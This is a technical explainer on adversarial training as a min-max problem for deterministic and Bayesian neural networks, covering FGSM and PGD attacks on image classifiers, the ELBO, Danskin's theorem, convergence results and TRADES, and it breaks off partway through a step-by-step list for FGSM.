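# Adversarial training as a min-max problem, for deterministic and Bayesian neural networks

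## What are adversarial examples, and what makes a neural network Bayesian?

Adversarial training is a method for making neural networks withstand inputs altered to make them fail. A neural network is a function with many adjustable parameters, called weights. Ordinary training adjusts the weights until the loss, a measure of how wrong the network's outputs are, is small on a set of examples. Adversarial training searches for the small alteration to each example that raises the loss most, and fits the weights to the altered example instead. Researchers developed the method for deterministic networks, which keep one fixed setting of the weights after training. A Bayesian neural network (BNN) keeps a probability distribution over settings of the weights and averages its predictions over that distribution. Several groups have tried to extend adversarial training to BNNs, but researchers disagree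 about whether the result still counts as Bayesian inference.

### Adversarial examples

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, introduced the term. They took an image $x$, chose a wrong label $l$, and looked for the smallest change $r$ that would make a classifier $f$ answer $l$:

$$\min_r \|r\|_2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad f(x+r)=l, \quad x+r\in[0,1]^n$$

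Here $n$ is the number of pixel values, and the last condition keeps each pixel of the altered image within its allowed range. The exact minimum is hard to compute, so they approximated it with a standard optimiser. For every network and every image they studied, they found a misclassified image that a person could hardly tell from the original.

Adversarial changes can cause errors even when they are smaller than random noise that the network tolerates. On MNIST, a collection of small images of handwritten digits, one network fell to zero accuracy on its training images under changes averaging 0.058 per pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1. Gaussian noise of size 0.1, nearly twice as large, caused the same network no errors. The network tolerates changes in almost any direction, but the optimiser finds one that causes errors. Images altered to fool a larger network also made this one err 20.3%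 of the time.

A small, chosen change to an input can alter a neural network's prediction when larger random noise does not. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) explains this with a linear model, whose output is $w^\top x$. Adding a change $\eta$ to the input adds $w^\top\eta$ to the output. If no entry of $\eta$ may exceed $\epsilon$ in size, the attacker increases the output most by setting each entry to $+\epsilon$ or $-\epsilon$, matching the sign of its weight. With $n$ inputs and weights of average magnitude $m$, the output then increases by $\epsilon m n$, which grows with the number of inputs even though the change to each input stays the same size. Zero-mean noise has an expected effect of zero because its positive and negative contributions cancel on average.

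They claimed that real networks are close enough to linear for the same trick to work, with the gradient of the loss (the direction in which changing the input raises the loss fastest) in place of the weights. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) takes one step of size $\epsilon$ along the sign of that gradient. With $\epsilon = 0.25$ on MNIST, it made a maxout network, which is built from piecewise linear units, misclassify 89.4% of the altered images with an average confidence of 97.6%. The success of such a crude attack supports the linear account, though it hardly shows that linearity is the only cause.

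Most later work reverses the problem of Szegedy and colleagues by fixing the maximum size of the change in advance and measuring how much a change within that limit can harm the model's predictions. For an input $x$ with true label $y$, an adversarial example is an input $x+\delta$, with $\|\delta\|\le\epsilon$, that the model misclassifies. The limit $\epsilon$ is called the perturbation budget, and it is meaningful only for a given norm, which defines the size of $\delta$. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single pixel value. The ℓ2 norm is the Euclidean length, $\sqrt{\sum_i \delta_i^2}$.

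Papers on colour images often state an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255. An 8-bit image stores the red, green and blue of each pixel as whole numbers from 0 to 255, which researchers usually divide by 255 to scale them to between 0 and 1. A budget of 8/255 lets the attacker move each number by up to 8 steps, about 3% of the range, so a red value of 120 can end anywhere between 112 and 128. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) points out that the attacker must also clip values that would leave the range. An image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 such numbers, and moving them all by 8/255 produces a change with an ℓ2 length of about 1.74. Unlike an ℓ∞ budget, an ℓ2 budget lets the attacker change some numbers more by changing others less. With an ℓ2 budget of 0.5, the attacker can move a single number by half its range, or all 3,072 by a little over two steps each.

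The budget is a proxy for the requirement that the change leave the correct answer the same, which is harder to formalise. Goodfellow and colleagues justified very small budgets by noting that an 8-bit image discards differences below 1/255, so a classifier's output should not depend on them. That argument does not extend to 8/255, where the only justification is that people still recognise the picture. The large budget of 0.25 on MNIST has the same justification, since MNIST pixels mostly represent either ink or no ink, and people can still read the digits when some pixels are grey.

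A full threat model also includes what the attacker knows. A white-box attacker knows the architecture and weights and can compute gradients through the model, while a black-box attacker can only submit inputs and see the outputs. The white-box setting is the stricter test of a defence and the usual one in this literature.

A classifier's clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test inputs that it classifies correctly. Its robust accuracy is the share that it still classifies correctly under a stated attack and budget. Maxout networks of the kind that Goodfellow and colleagues attacked had a clean accuracy of about 99% on digits (an error rate of 0.94%) and a robust accuracy of 10.6% under FGSM at 0.25. Robust accuracy is reported with the name of the attack because an attack can miss perturbations that cause errors. The measured value is therefore an upper bound on accuracy under the worst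 perturbation within the budget.

### Prior, likelihood and posterior

A classification network with weights $w$ turns an input $x$ into a probability $p(y\mid x,w)$ for each label $y$. Given training data $D$ of labelled examples $(x_i,y_i)$, the likelihood of a setting of the weights is the probability that it gives to all the observed labels together:

$$p(D\mid w)=\prod_i p(y_i\mid x_i,w)$$

This product is the probability of the labels given the inputs and weights. Minimising the usual cross-entropy loss is the same as maximising the product's logarithm, and ordinary training keeps the single setting of the weights that does best. *Weight Uncertainty in Neural Networks* (Blundell, Cornebise and colleagues, 2015) describes the common refinement, which also produces a single setting. It adds to this logarithm the logarithm of a prior $p(w)$, a distribution that expresses which weights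 are plausible before any data are seen. A Gaussian prior gives weight decay, a penalty on large weights.

Bayesian inference keeps all the settings and reweights them. Bayes' rule gives the posterior, the distribution of the weights once the data are in:

$$p(w\mid D)=\frac{p(D\mid w)\,p(w)}{p(D)}, \qquad p(D)=\int p(D\mid w)\,p(w)\,dw$$

The denominator $p(D)$ is the evidence. To classify a new input $x^*$, the network averages the predictions of all settings, each with its posterior weight, and this average is the posterior predictive:

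$$p(y\mid x^*,D)=\int p(y\mid x^*,w)\,p(w\mid D)\,dw$$

Suppose a network has only two possible weight settings, A and B, each with prior probability 0.5. A gives the training labels a probability of 0.8, and B gives them 0.2. The evidence is 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.5, so the posterior is 0.8 for A and 0.2 for B. If A gives a new image a 90% chance of showing a cat and B gives it 40%, the posterior predictive probability of a cat is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 80%.

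For a real network, the sum over two settings becomes an integral over all the weights. A grid with ten values per weight would need $10^d$ evaluations for $d$ weights, and $d$ runs into the hundreds of thousands even for small image classifiers. Because the network is non-linear in its weights, the integral has no closed form either. Simpler models can have the same problem. Blei, Kucukelbir and McAuliffe (2016), in *Variational Inference*, show that for a mixture of $K$ Gaussians, the evidence of $n$ data points is a sum of $K^n$ terms. A neural network's posterior is also badly shaped, with many separate peaks.

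### The evidence lower bound

Variational inference replaces the posterior by the best member of a family of manageable distributions $q(w)$. "Best" means closest in Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, $\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p)=\mathbb{E}_q[\log q-\log p]$, which is zero when the two distributions coincide and positive otherwise. The obvious difficulty is that nobody can compute the divergence from an unknown posterior. A short derivation gets round it. The log evidence does not depend on $w$, so averaging it over $q$ changes nothing, and Bayes' rule lets one write $p(D)$ as $p(D,w)/p(w\mid D)$:

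$$\log p(D)=\mathbb{E}_q\!\left[\log\frac{p(D,w)}{p(w\mid D)}\right]=\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_q\!\left[\log\frac{p(D,w)}{q(w)}\right]}_{\text{ELBO}(q)}+\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_q\!\left[\log\frac{q(w)}{p(w\mid D)}\right]}_{\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p(w\mid D))}$$

The second step only multiplies and divides by $q(w)$ inside the logarithm. Since the divergence is never negative, the first term can never exceed the log evidence, hence its name, the evidence lower bound or ELBO. Splitting $p(D,w)$ into likelihood and prior gives the form that people train with:

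$$\text{ELBO}(q)=\mathbb{E}_q[\log p(D\mid w)]-\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p(w))$$

Everything in it can be computed or estimated by sampling. The first term favors distributions whose networks assign high probability to the labels, and the second keeps $q$ close to the prior.

In the toy case, if $q$ is the prior, with probability 0.5 on each of A and B, the ELBO is 0.5 ln 0.8 + 0.5 ln 0.2 = −0.916 and the divergence from the true posterior is 0.223. They add up to −0.693, which is ln 0.5, the log evidence. If $q$ instead puts 0.8 on A and 0.2 on B, the ELBO rises to −0.693 and the divergence drops to zero.

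Maximising the ELBO counts as approximate Bayesian inference only because raising the ELBO lowers the divergence between $q$ and the posterior by the same amount. *Frequentist Asymptotics of Variational Laplace* (2025) explains that this follows from the log evidence, the sum of the two terms, being fixed for fixed data. If the data in the likelihood term changed with $q$, the log evidence would no longer be constant, and a higher value of the objective would not by itself mean that $q$ was closer to any particular posterior.

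### Ways of approximating the posterior

The most common choice of $q$ is the mean-field Gaussian, which gives every weight its own mean and standard deviation and treats the weights as independent. Blundell and colleagues train it with Bayes by Backprop. Each step draws standard Gaussian noise $\xi$, forms the weights as $w=\mu+\sigma\circ\xi$, where $\circ$ is elementwise multiplication, and passes the gradient of the objective back to $\mu$ and $\sigma$. This only doubles the number of parameters, so the method scales to large networks. Liu, Li and colleagues (2018) use the mean-field Gaussian in *ADV-BNN* for its simplicity, but note that weights within one convolutional filter seem to be strongly correlated, which independent Gaussians can't represent. Blei and colleagues add that variational inference generally underestimates the variance of the posterior. This is because the divergence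 heavily penalizes $q$ for putting probability where the posterior has almost none, but only lightly for leaving out a region where the posterior has some.

Monte Carlo dropout takes even less computation. Dropout sets randomly chosen units of the network to zero at each training step. Gal and Ghahramani (2015), in *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation*, keep it switched on at prediction time, run the same input through the network many times and average the outputs. They argue that dropout training in effect minimises the divergence between the distribution $q$ defined by this random switching and the posterior of a deep Gaussian process, a layered probability distribution over functions. The method works on any network already trained with dropout, but its Bayesian interpretation is disputed. *Unreliable Uncertainty Estimates with Monte Carlo Dropout* (2025) lists objections to that interpretation,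 as well as the method's strong sensitivity to the dropout settings and poor agreement with true posteriors.

Very different weights can compute the same function, for instance after two hidden units swap places, and this makes closeness in weight space a doubtful goal. Function-space variational inference, the subject of *Tractable Function-Space Variational Inference in Bayesian Neural Networks* (2023), optimises over the functions that the weights induce. A function has values at infinitely many inputs, so in practice the comparison has to make do with finitely many of them. Feng, Rudner and colleagues (2024), in *Attacking Bayes*, describe its uncertainty estimates as the state of the art in computer vision. (Rudner is also an author of the method.)

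Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC) draws samples from the posterior itself instead of approximating it with a family $q$. It simulates a particle moving over a surface defined by the posterior density. This requires only the numerator of Bayes' rule and its gradient, so the evidence can remain unknown. The samples are exact if HMC runs long enough, but that is difficult in practice. In *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?*, Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues (2021) ran it for a 20-layer network on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs, using 512 of Google's specialised processors. Each sample took 70,248 gradient computations over the training images, and the whole run took as much computation as 60 million epochs (passes through the data) of ordinary training. They presented HMC as a measurement tool and said it was not meant for practical use. Even with this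 much computation, there were clear signs that the chains had not converged for some individual weights, although their predictions mostly agreed.

Feng and colleagues put the practical ceiling for HMC at a few hundred thousand parameters. This ceiling reflects the available compute and the dataset more than a hard limit, since Carbone, Laurenti and colleagues (2020), in *Robustness of Bayesian Neural Networks to Gradient-Based Attacks*, ran HMC on MNIST with about 1.8 million parameters. Samplers that use small batches of data need less compute and can handle larger networks. *Position* (2026), which argues for sampling over variational methods, describes them as feasible up to tens of millions of parameters but acknowledges that billion-parameter models allow only crude approximations.

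The choice of $q$ matters quite a lot, judging by Izmailov and colleagues' comparison with their HMC samples. Deep ensembles, which are several ordinary networks trained from different random starts, made predictions closer to HMC's than standard variational inference did. In most papers, a result about "a Bayesian neural network" is a result about one particular $q$, so it may not carry over to the posterior that $q$ replaces.

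### Point masses and two kinds of uncertainty

If $q$ puts all its probability on a single setting $w^*$, the average over $q$ has one term, the prediction is $p(y\mid x,w^*)$, and the model is an ordinary deterministic network. Carbone and colleagues describe standard training this way, as Bayesian inference that replaces the posterior with a spike at its highest point. The same formula therefore gives the predictions of both kinds of network. The ELBO does not extend to the deterministic case as easily, because the divergence of a spike from a continuous prior is infinite. Training with a prior penalty keeps the log prior and drops the infinite term.

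What the spike loses is any record of how far other plausible weights would disagree. A model can be unsure because the data are noisy, as when a scrawled digit might honestly be a 1 or a 7, and more training data would not help. This is aleatoric uncertainty. It can also be unsure because the training data leave the weights undetermined, which is epistemic uncertainty. The entropy $\mathcal{H}$, a measure of how evenly a distribution spreads over the labels, separates the two in the decomposition that Feng and colleagues use:

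$$\mathcal{H}\big(\mathbb{E}_q[p(y\mid x,w)]\big)=\mathbb{E}_q\big[\mathcal{H}(p(y\mid x,w))\big]+\mathcal{I}(y;w)$$

The left side is the total uncertainty of the averaged prediction. The first term on the right is the average uncertainty of the individual networks, and the mutual information $\mathcal{I}(y;w)$ measures how much the label depends on which network one draws. If two equally weighted networks both assign 50% to cat and 50% to dog, all the uncertainty is aleatoric. If one assigns 100% to cat and the other 100% to dog, the averaged prediction is still 50–50, but all the uncertainty is epistemic. Izmailov and colleagues saw something like the second case in their HMC samples, where the probability of the true label for some test images was near 1 in some samples and near 0 in others.

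For a deterministic network the mutual information is always zero, so it cannot detect the second situation. This is why researchers hope that Bayesian networks might resist or at least flag adversarial examples, which deterministic networks often misclassify with high confidence. A $q$ that is too narrow will understate the mutual information.

### The worst case for a distribution

With one fixed $w$, the attacker's problem is well defined: find the $\delta$ within the budget that maximises the loss $L(x+\delta,w)$. With a distribution over weights, every draw has a worst perturbation of its own, and these need not agree. Imagine two equally likely networks, one that fails when the image gets slightly brighter and one that fails when it gets slightly darker. An attacker who sees which network is about to answer wins every time, and one who has to commit beforehand wins half the time. In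 symbols,

$$\mathbb{E}_{q}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon}L(x+\delta,w)\Big]\;\ge\;\max_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon}\mathbb{E}_{q}\big[L(x+\delta,w)\big]$$

Liu and colleagues use the right-hand side for their attacker, who needs a single perturbation that fools the network under most draws of the weights. Carbone and colleagues define the worst case by the same averaged loss, while Feng and colleagues target the loss of the averaged prediction, which is a third quantity. Adversarial training requires the same choice of what "worst case" means for a model that is a distribution, because the likelihood term of the ELBO is an average over $q$ and the maximum can go inside or outside it.

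## What does the min-max objective ask for, and why can gradient descent train on it?

For a network with fixed weights, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote adversarial training as a single optimisation problem:

$$\min_{w}\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{P}}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon}L(x+\delta,y,w)\Big]$$

Here $L(x+\delta,y,w)$ is the loss on the altered input, and $\mathcal{P}$ is the distribution of labelled examples. The inner maximisation is the attacker's problem for one example. The expectation averages these worst losses, so each example has its own perturbation. The outer minimisation is over the weights $w$. The attacker moves second and already knows $w$, as in the white-box setting.

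A low inner maximum rules out every attack within the budget, including attacks not yet invented. With cross-entropy, a worst-case loss below ln 2 (about 0.693) on an image means the network gives the true label more than half the probability at every allowed perturbation, so none of them can change its answer. This is why Mądry and colleagues preferred the formulation to defences against particular attacks. But the guarantee requires the true maximum, and the loss found by an attack that misses it will be too low.

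Nobody knows $\mathcal{P}$ either, so training averages over the available examples. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) points out that bounds from learning theory justify this substitution but don't help compute the maximum. To compute it, researchers mostly rely on gradient steps on the input.

### Worst cases instead of extra data

Mądry and colleagues trace the formulation to the statistician Abraham Wald, who in the 1930s and 1940s studied decision rules that minimise the maximum risk. The idea later developed into the field of robust optimisation, where the goal is a decision that works for every value of an uncertain quantity within a stated set. In adversarial training, the uncertain quantity is the input and the set is the perturbation budget.

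A common earlier defence was to add images made with FGSM to the training data. Mądry and colleagues show that this is a rough version of the same problem. If the loss were linear in $\delta$, the FGSM step would solve the inner maximisation exactly, and the outer problem would be ordinary training with every image replaced by its FGSM version. The objective has no separate term for clean images, but since $\delta=0$ is always within the budget, the worst-case loss is never below the clean loss. Reducing the worst-case loss therefore lowers an upper bound on the clean loss.

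The worst perturbation depends on the weights, so the worst adversarial example before an update may be harmless after it. A fixed collection of adversarial images therefore can't replace the maximum, and the training loop has to search again at each step. The search also has to come close to the maximum. Mądry and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network on FGSM images with a budget of 8/255, and it classified 95.1% of FGSM test images correctly but none of those made by projected gradient descent (PGD), which repeats the gradient step several times.

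### A case with an exact answer

Logistic regression is one of the few models for which the inner maximum has a formula. With labels $y=\pm1$, its loss is $\ln(1+e^{-m})$, where $m=y\,w^\top x$ is the margin. The margin is positive when the answer is right and grows with confidence. The loss falls as the margin rises, so the attacker wants the lowest margin within the budget. As with the linear model of Goodfellow and colleagues, the best attack under an ℓ∞ budget moves every coordinate by the full $\epsilon$, here with $\delta_i=-\epsilon\,y\,\mathrm{sign}(w_i)$. This lowers the margin by $\epsilon\|w\|_1$, where $\|w\|_1$ is the sum of the absolute weights. The adversarial loss is therefore

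$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon}\ln\big(1+e^{-y\,w^\top(x+\delta)}\big)=\ln\big(1+e^{-y\,w^\top x+\epsilon\|w\|_1}\big)$$

The chosen $\delta$ is also the FGSM step. *On Neural Network Approximation of Ideal Adversarial Attack* (Haldar and Song, 2023) confirms that FGSM gives the exact worst-case perturbation for linear and logistic regression.

For $w=(2,-1)$, $x=(1,0.5)$, $y=+1$ and $\epsilon=0.3$, the clean margin is 2 × 1 − 1 × 0.5 = 1.5 and the loss is 0.201. The attack lowers the first coordinate and raises the second, which moves the input to (0.7, 0.8). The absolute weights sum to 3, so the attack reduces the margin by 0.3 × 3 = 0.9, to 0.6, and raises the loss to 0.437.

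Training on the worst case differs from adding all the perturbed inputs as extra data. In the same example, the box of allowed inputs has four corners, with margins of 2.4, 1.8, 1.2 and 0.6. Training on all four corners as additional examples would give an average loss of 0.235, barely above the clean loss, because the other three corners have lower losses than the worst one. An adversarial example can also stop being the worst case as the weights change. If training changes the weights to (2, 1), the stored input (0.7, 0.8) has a margin of 2.2, while the new worst input, (0.7, 0.2), has a margin of 1.6.

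The term $\epsilon\|w\|_1$ is inside the logarithm of the adversarial loss, whereas an ℓ1 weight penalty adds a multiple of $\|w\|_1$ to the loss itself to keep the weights small. A penalty of $0.3\|w\|_1$ increases the loss by 0.3 per unit of $\|w\|_1$, whatever the data. Inside the logarithm, the rate of increase is 0.3 times the probability of the wrong label under attack, which in the example is 0.3 × 0.354 = 0.106. If all the weights grow tenfold, the attacked margin rises to 6 and the adversarial loss falls to 0.0025, but the ℓ1 penalty rises from 0.9 to 9. Scaling up the weights lowers the adversarial loss wherever the attacked margin is positive, so the min-max objective mostly affects the direction of $w$.

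Feng and Paudice (2026), in *Adversarial Training with Large Step Sizes*, prove a precise version of this. They assume that some linear classifier correctly classifies every allowed perturbation of every training point. Gradient descent then makes the weights grow without limit, and their direction converges to the one with the largest worst-case margin per unit of weight length. That direction can differ from the one that ordinary training finds. One of their datasets consists of two points, (0.5, 0.25) and (0.5, 0.5), both labeled +1, with a perturbation budget of 0.25. Ordinary training tends to the direction (0.89, 0.45), while adversarial training tends to (1, 0). The attacker can reduce the first point's second coordinate to zero, so a positive weight on that coordinate adds nothing to that point's worst-case margin. Compared with ordinary training, adversarial training raises the smallest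 worst-case margin from 0.224 to 0.25 but lowers the smallest clean margin from 0.559 to 0.5.

### Danskin's theorem

A neural network has no such formula, and gradient descent needs the gradient of the inner maximum with respect to the weights. In the 1960s, John Danskin published a theorem in work on max-min problems and the allocation of weapons. It shows that, under certain conditions, we can compute this gradient without differentiating through the search for the worst perturbation, even though that perturbation changes with the weights.

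Write $\phi(w)=\max_{\delta\in S}L(x+\delta,y,w)$ for the worst-case loss on one example, where $S$ is the set of allowed perturbations, and $S^*(w)$ for the perturbations that attain the maximum. Suppose that $S$ is closed and bounded, that the loss is differentiable in $w$ for each $\delta$, and that this gradient is continuous in $w$ and $\delta$ together. Then the slope of $\phi$ in any direction $h$ is

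$$\phi'(w;h)=\max_{\delta\in S^*(w)}h^\top\nabla_w L(x+\delta,y,w)$$

If there is only one maximiser $\delta^*$, this reduces to

$$\nabla\phi(w)=\nabla_w L(x+\delta^*,y,w)$$

Each training step can therefore find the worst perturbation $\delta^*$, hold it fixed, and take an ordinary gradient step on the perturbed input. The change in $\delta^*$ as the weights change doesn't contribute to the gradient, because $\delta^*$ already maximizes the loss over the allowed perturbations and adjusting it can't increase the loss to first order.

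We can check this on the logistic example. Differentiating the closed form gives $0.354\times(-x+\epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(w))$ = 0.354 × (−0.7, −0.8) = (−0.248, −0.283). Danskin's theorem gives the same vector by holding the attacked input fixed at (0.7, 0.8) and taking the usual logistic gradient there, −0.354 × (0.7, 0.8). A descent step of size 1 moves the weights to (2.248, −0.717) and lowers the true worst-case loss from 0.437 to 0.313. The clean gradient is (−0.182, −0.091), so an ordinary step would mostly increase the first weight. The adversarial step changes the second weight more than the first, shrinking it towards zero.

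### Where the theorem stops applying

Most image classifiers violate the conditions in several ways. Probably the least serious is that the loss is not differentiable everywhere, because their standard unit, the ReLU, outputs $\max(0,z)$, which has a kink at zero. Mądry and colleagues answer that the kinks form a set of measure zero, which training should never hit exactly. *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness* (2023) addresses the problem more carefully with a version of the theorem for non-smooth losses, which replaces the gradient with a set of generalised gradients. But this version needs its own regularity condition, which the function $-\max(0,z)$ violates at zero. A ReLU followed by a negative weight has exactly this shape.

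Ties between maximisers are harder to handle. Mądry and colleagues stated as a corollary that, if the gradient at any maximiser is non-zero, stepping against it lowers the worst-case loss. *Finding Actual Descent Directions for Adversarial Training* (Latorre, Krawczuk and colleagues, 2023) showed that this is false. Cevher, one of Latorre's co-authors, spells out the counterexample in the lecture slides *Adversarial training should be cast as a non-zero sum game*. Let the loss be $w\delta$, with a single weight $w$ and $\delta$ between −1 and 1, so that the worst-case loss is $|w|$. At $w=0$ every $\delta$ gives a loss of zero and is therefore a maximiser. Picking $\delta=1$ gives a gradient of 1, so a descent step of any size makes $w$ negative. The attacker then switches to $\delta=-1$, and the worst-case loss rises above zero. The logistic formula has the same kink whenever a weight is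 exactly zero, because $\|w\|_1$ is a sum of absolute values.

The original proof contains a mistake. Mądry and colleagues showed that the worst-case loss rises along the gradient and concluded that it falls in the opposite direction. That follows for a differentiable function, but a maximum of several functions can rise in both directions, as $|w| = \max(w, -w)$ does at zero.

It is less clear how often real networks have such ties. Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several images. The searches ended at maxima that were far apart but had nearly the same loss. Cevher reports similar measurements and concludes that the best perturbations are typically not unique. These results are evidence of near-ties, but the counterexample needs exact ties. With a near-tie, stepping against the gradient at the top maximiser still lowers the worst-case loss, but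 perhaps only for a very short step, after which a different perturbation becomes the worst. Training with ordinary step sizes could overshoot that point and run into much the same problem as in the counterexample.

Latorre and colleagues proposed a remedy, Danskin's Descent Direction (DDi), which looks for the direction that lowers the loss fastest for all the maximisers at once. *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness* (2024) explains that the method approximates this direction from a finite number of maximisers, since there can be infinitely many. On CIFAR-10, DDi gained robustness faster than PGD early in training and was more stable. But PGD still did better on networks with ReLUs and batch normalisation, which rescales a layer's values using statistics of the current batch. Latorre and colleagues acknowledge that current theory can't explain this. PGD's direction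 is theoretically wrong but works better on the networks people actually use, so ties between maximisers can hardly be the main thing holding adversarial training back.

Nor do attacks find exact maximisers. In the worst case this can stop training altogether, as a one-weight network in *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness* illustrates. The problem is

$$\min_{w}\;\max_{-1\le x'\le1}\;\max(wx',0)^2$$

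At $w=1$ the worst input is $x'=1$, with a loss of 1 and a gradient of 2 with respect to the weight. At $x'=0$ the gradients with respect to the input and the weight are both zero. If the gradient search for the worst input starts there, it stays there, and the weight never changes even though the worst-case loss is still 1.

Mądry and colleagues partly defend inexact attacks by arguing that a local maximum is the global maximum of some smaller region around it. If the other conditions of Danskin's theorem hold, the gradient there is correct for an attacker confined to that region. An update can then repair the failure that the attack found, though the worst-case loss over the full budget may stay the same or rise. *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019) acknowledges that the theorem does not strictly apply to inexact maximisers and justifies the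 method by its results.

### What is known about convergence

If the loss is convex in the weights for every fixed perturbation, the worst-case loss is convex too, because a maximum of convex functions is convex. This condition holds for logistic regression but not for neural networks. *Decentralized Adversarial Training over Graphs* (2023) uses the convexity of the worst-case loss, along with Danskin's theorem, to build training algorithms.

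Even in the convex case, convergence can be very slow. Feng and Paudice show that on a fixed dataset of the kind described above, the adversarial logistic loss falls roughly as $1/t$ after $t$ steps. The direction of the weights converges much more slowly, with an error of order $\ln\ln t/\ln t$, and the two-point dataset attains this rate. No single rate for the loss covers all datasets, because for any budget and any number of steps, there is a dataset on which the loss is still above its best value by an amount that depends only on the budget. In ordinary logistic regression, large steps make the loss oscillate at first but can speed up convergence later. In adversarial training, large steps can make the loss rise again and again indefinitely.

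Treating training as a game between attacker and classifier does not guarantee convergence either. *Nash Equilibria and Pitfalls of Adversarial Training* studies a linear game with one equilibrium, a pair of strategies where neither side gains by changing only its own. The classifier in that pair is provably robust, but training that alternates between attacks and updates can fail to reach it.

For deep networks, the support for training on this objective with gradient descent is empirical. Mądry and colleagues saw the loss on adversarial training images decline steadily on both MNIST and CIFAR-10, which is good evidence that gradient descent makes progress against the attack used in training. But the loss was measured on perturbations found by that same attack, which may miss stronger ones, so it gives only a lower bound on the objective.

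### Why capacity matters

The worst-case loss can remain high even if gradient descent finds the best possible weights. Mądry and colleagues illustrate this with points in a plane that a straight line separates. Under an ℓ∞ budget, each point becomes a square, and the line may cut through some of the squares. A boundary that avoids all the squares has to bend more, so the classifier needs more capacity, meaning it must be able to represent a richer set of functions.

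"Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks" tested how network size affects adversarial training on MNIST, with a perturbation budget of 0.3. The smallest network had two convolutional layers, with 2 and 4 filters, and a hidden layer of 64 units. Each larger network doubled these sizes. Small networks that learned the digits well in ordinary training gave the same answer for every image when trained against PGD. An attacker can't change a constant answer, so it is a sensible solution for a network too small to represent the more complex decision boundary, but it is useless for classification. The adversarial training loss fell as the networks grew.

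The evidence on CIFAR-10 is more mixed. Making the layers of a residual network ten times wider raised its clean accuracy after adversarial training from 79.4% to 87.3%, but its robust accuracy under 20 steps of PGD with a budget of 8/255 rose only from 43.7% to 45.8%. In ordinary training, the same change raised clean accuracy from 92.7% to 95.2%. The extra width mostly recovered clean accuracy that the narrower network had lost in adversarial training. The results also don't show whether width helps because robust classification needs a more complicated boundary or because wide networks are easier to optimise.

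More capacity cannot help when the budget lets the attacker erase the difference between classes. In an example from Mądry and colleagues, pixels range from 0 to 1 and the budget is above 0.5, so the attacker can turn every image into the same uniform grey and no classifier can do better than chance.

### TRADES and other changes to the objective

The min-max objective has one setting, the budget, and no separate control over how much clean accuracy to give up. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, introduced one in their method TRADES. They start from an identity that splits the robust error, the share of inputs that some allowed perturbation makes the network misclassify:

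$$\text{robust error}=\text{natural error}+\text{boundary error}$$

The natural error is the share of inputs that the network misclassifies without an attack. The boundary error is the share of inputs that it classifies correctly but that are close enough to the decision boundary for an attack to succeed. The wide CIFAR-10 network above has a natural error of 12.7% and a robust error of 54.2% under PGD, so its boundary error is 41.5%. More than three quarters of its failures under attack are on images that it classifies correctly when they are unaltered.

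Neither error is differentiable, so Zhang and colleagues derived a differentiable upper bound and based the training loss on it. In the form that *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (2020) uses, without the terms that it adds for unlabelled data, the TRADES objective is

$$\min_w\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{P}}\Big[L(x,y,w)+\beta\max_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon}\mathrm{KL}\big(p(\cdot\mid x+\delta,w)\,\big\|\,p(\cdot\mid x,w)\big)\Big]$$

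(Some implementations put the clean prediction first in the divergence.) The first term is the ordinary loss on the clean input. The second measures how far an attacker can move the predicted probabilities away from the clean prediction, whether or not that prediction is right. At $\beta=0$ the objective is ordinary training, and a larger $\beta$ gives more weight to keeping predictions stable. A network that gives the same probabilities for every input makes the second term zero.

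In the logistic example, the attack lowers the probability of the true label from 0.818 to 0.646, and the divergence is 0.083. The TRADES loss is 0.284 with $\beta=1$ and 0.698 with $\beta=6$, compared with 0.437 for the min-max objective. The second term doesn't use the label, so training can also apply it to unlabelled images. Danskin's theorem also applies under the same conditions, because the attacker maximises the same term that training minimises.

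Robey, Latorre and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game*, object to a different part of the formulation, the use of cross-entropy both to train the network and to choose the attack. The training is meant to reduce the number of misclassified inputs. Cross-entropy, suitably scaled, is an upper bound on that error, so it is safe to minimise. The attacker maximises it, however, and raising an upper bound need not cause an error. Suppose one perturbation gives the true label a probability of 35% and two wrong labels 33% and 32%, while another gives the true label 45% and a wrong one 50%. The first has the higher cross-entropy loss, 1.05 against 0.80, but only the second causes a misclassification.

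Their attacker instead maximises the highest wrong-label score minus the true label's score, and the trainer minimises cross-entropy at the resulting perturbation. With two classes the change makes no difference, because lowering the probability of one label always raises that of the other. With more classes, the attacker still has the right goal, but the two players optimise different quantities. The argument for ignoring the movement of $\delta^*$ therefore no longer justifies the outer gradient step, even if the loss is smooth and the maximiser is exact and unique.

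## How does projected gradient descent find the attack, and what follows when it fails?

Adversarial training needs a damaging perturbation for every training image at every update, so the search has to be fast. Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020), in *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*, note that finding the exact maximum of the loss for a neural network is NP-hard, so no known method does it efficiently in general. Researchers therefore use the gradient of the loss with respect to the input to approximate it. Computing this gradient by backpropagation takes about as much computation as computing the gradient for the weights.

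### FGSM and PGD step by step

FGSM treats the loss as linear around the clean input. The best attack under an ℓ∞ budget is then the same as for a linear model, with the gradient in place of the weights:

$$\delta_{\text{FGSM}}=\epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(x,y,w)\big)$$

The attack has four steps:

1. Compute the gradient of the loss at the clean input.
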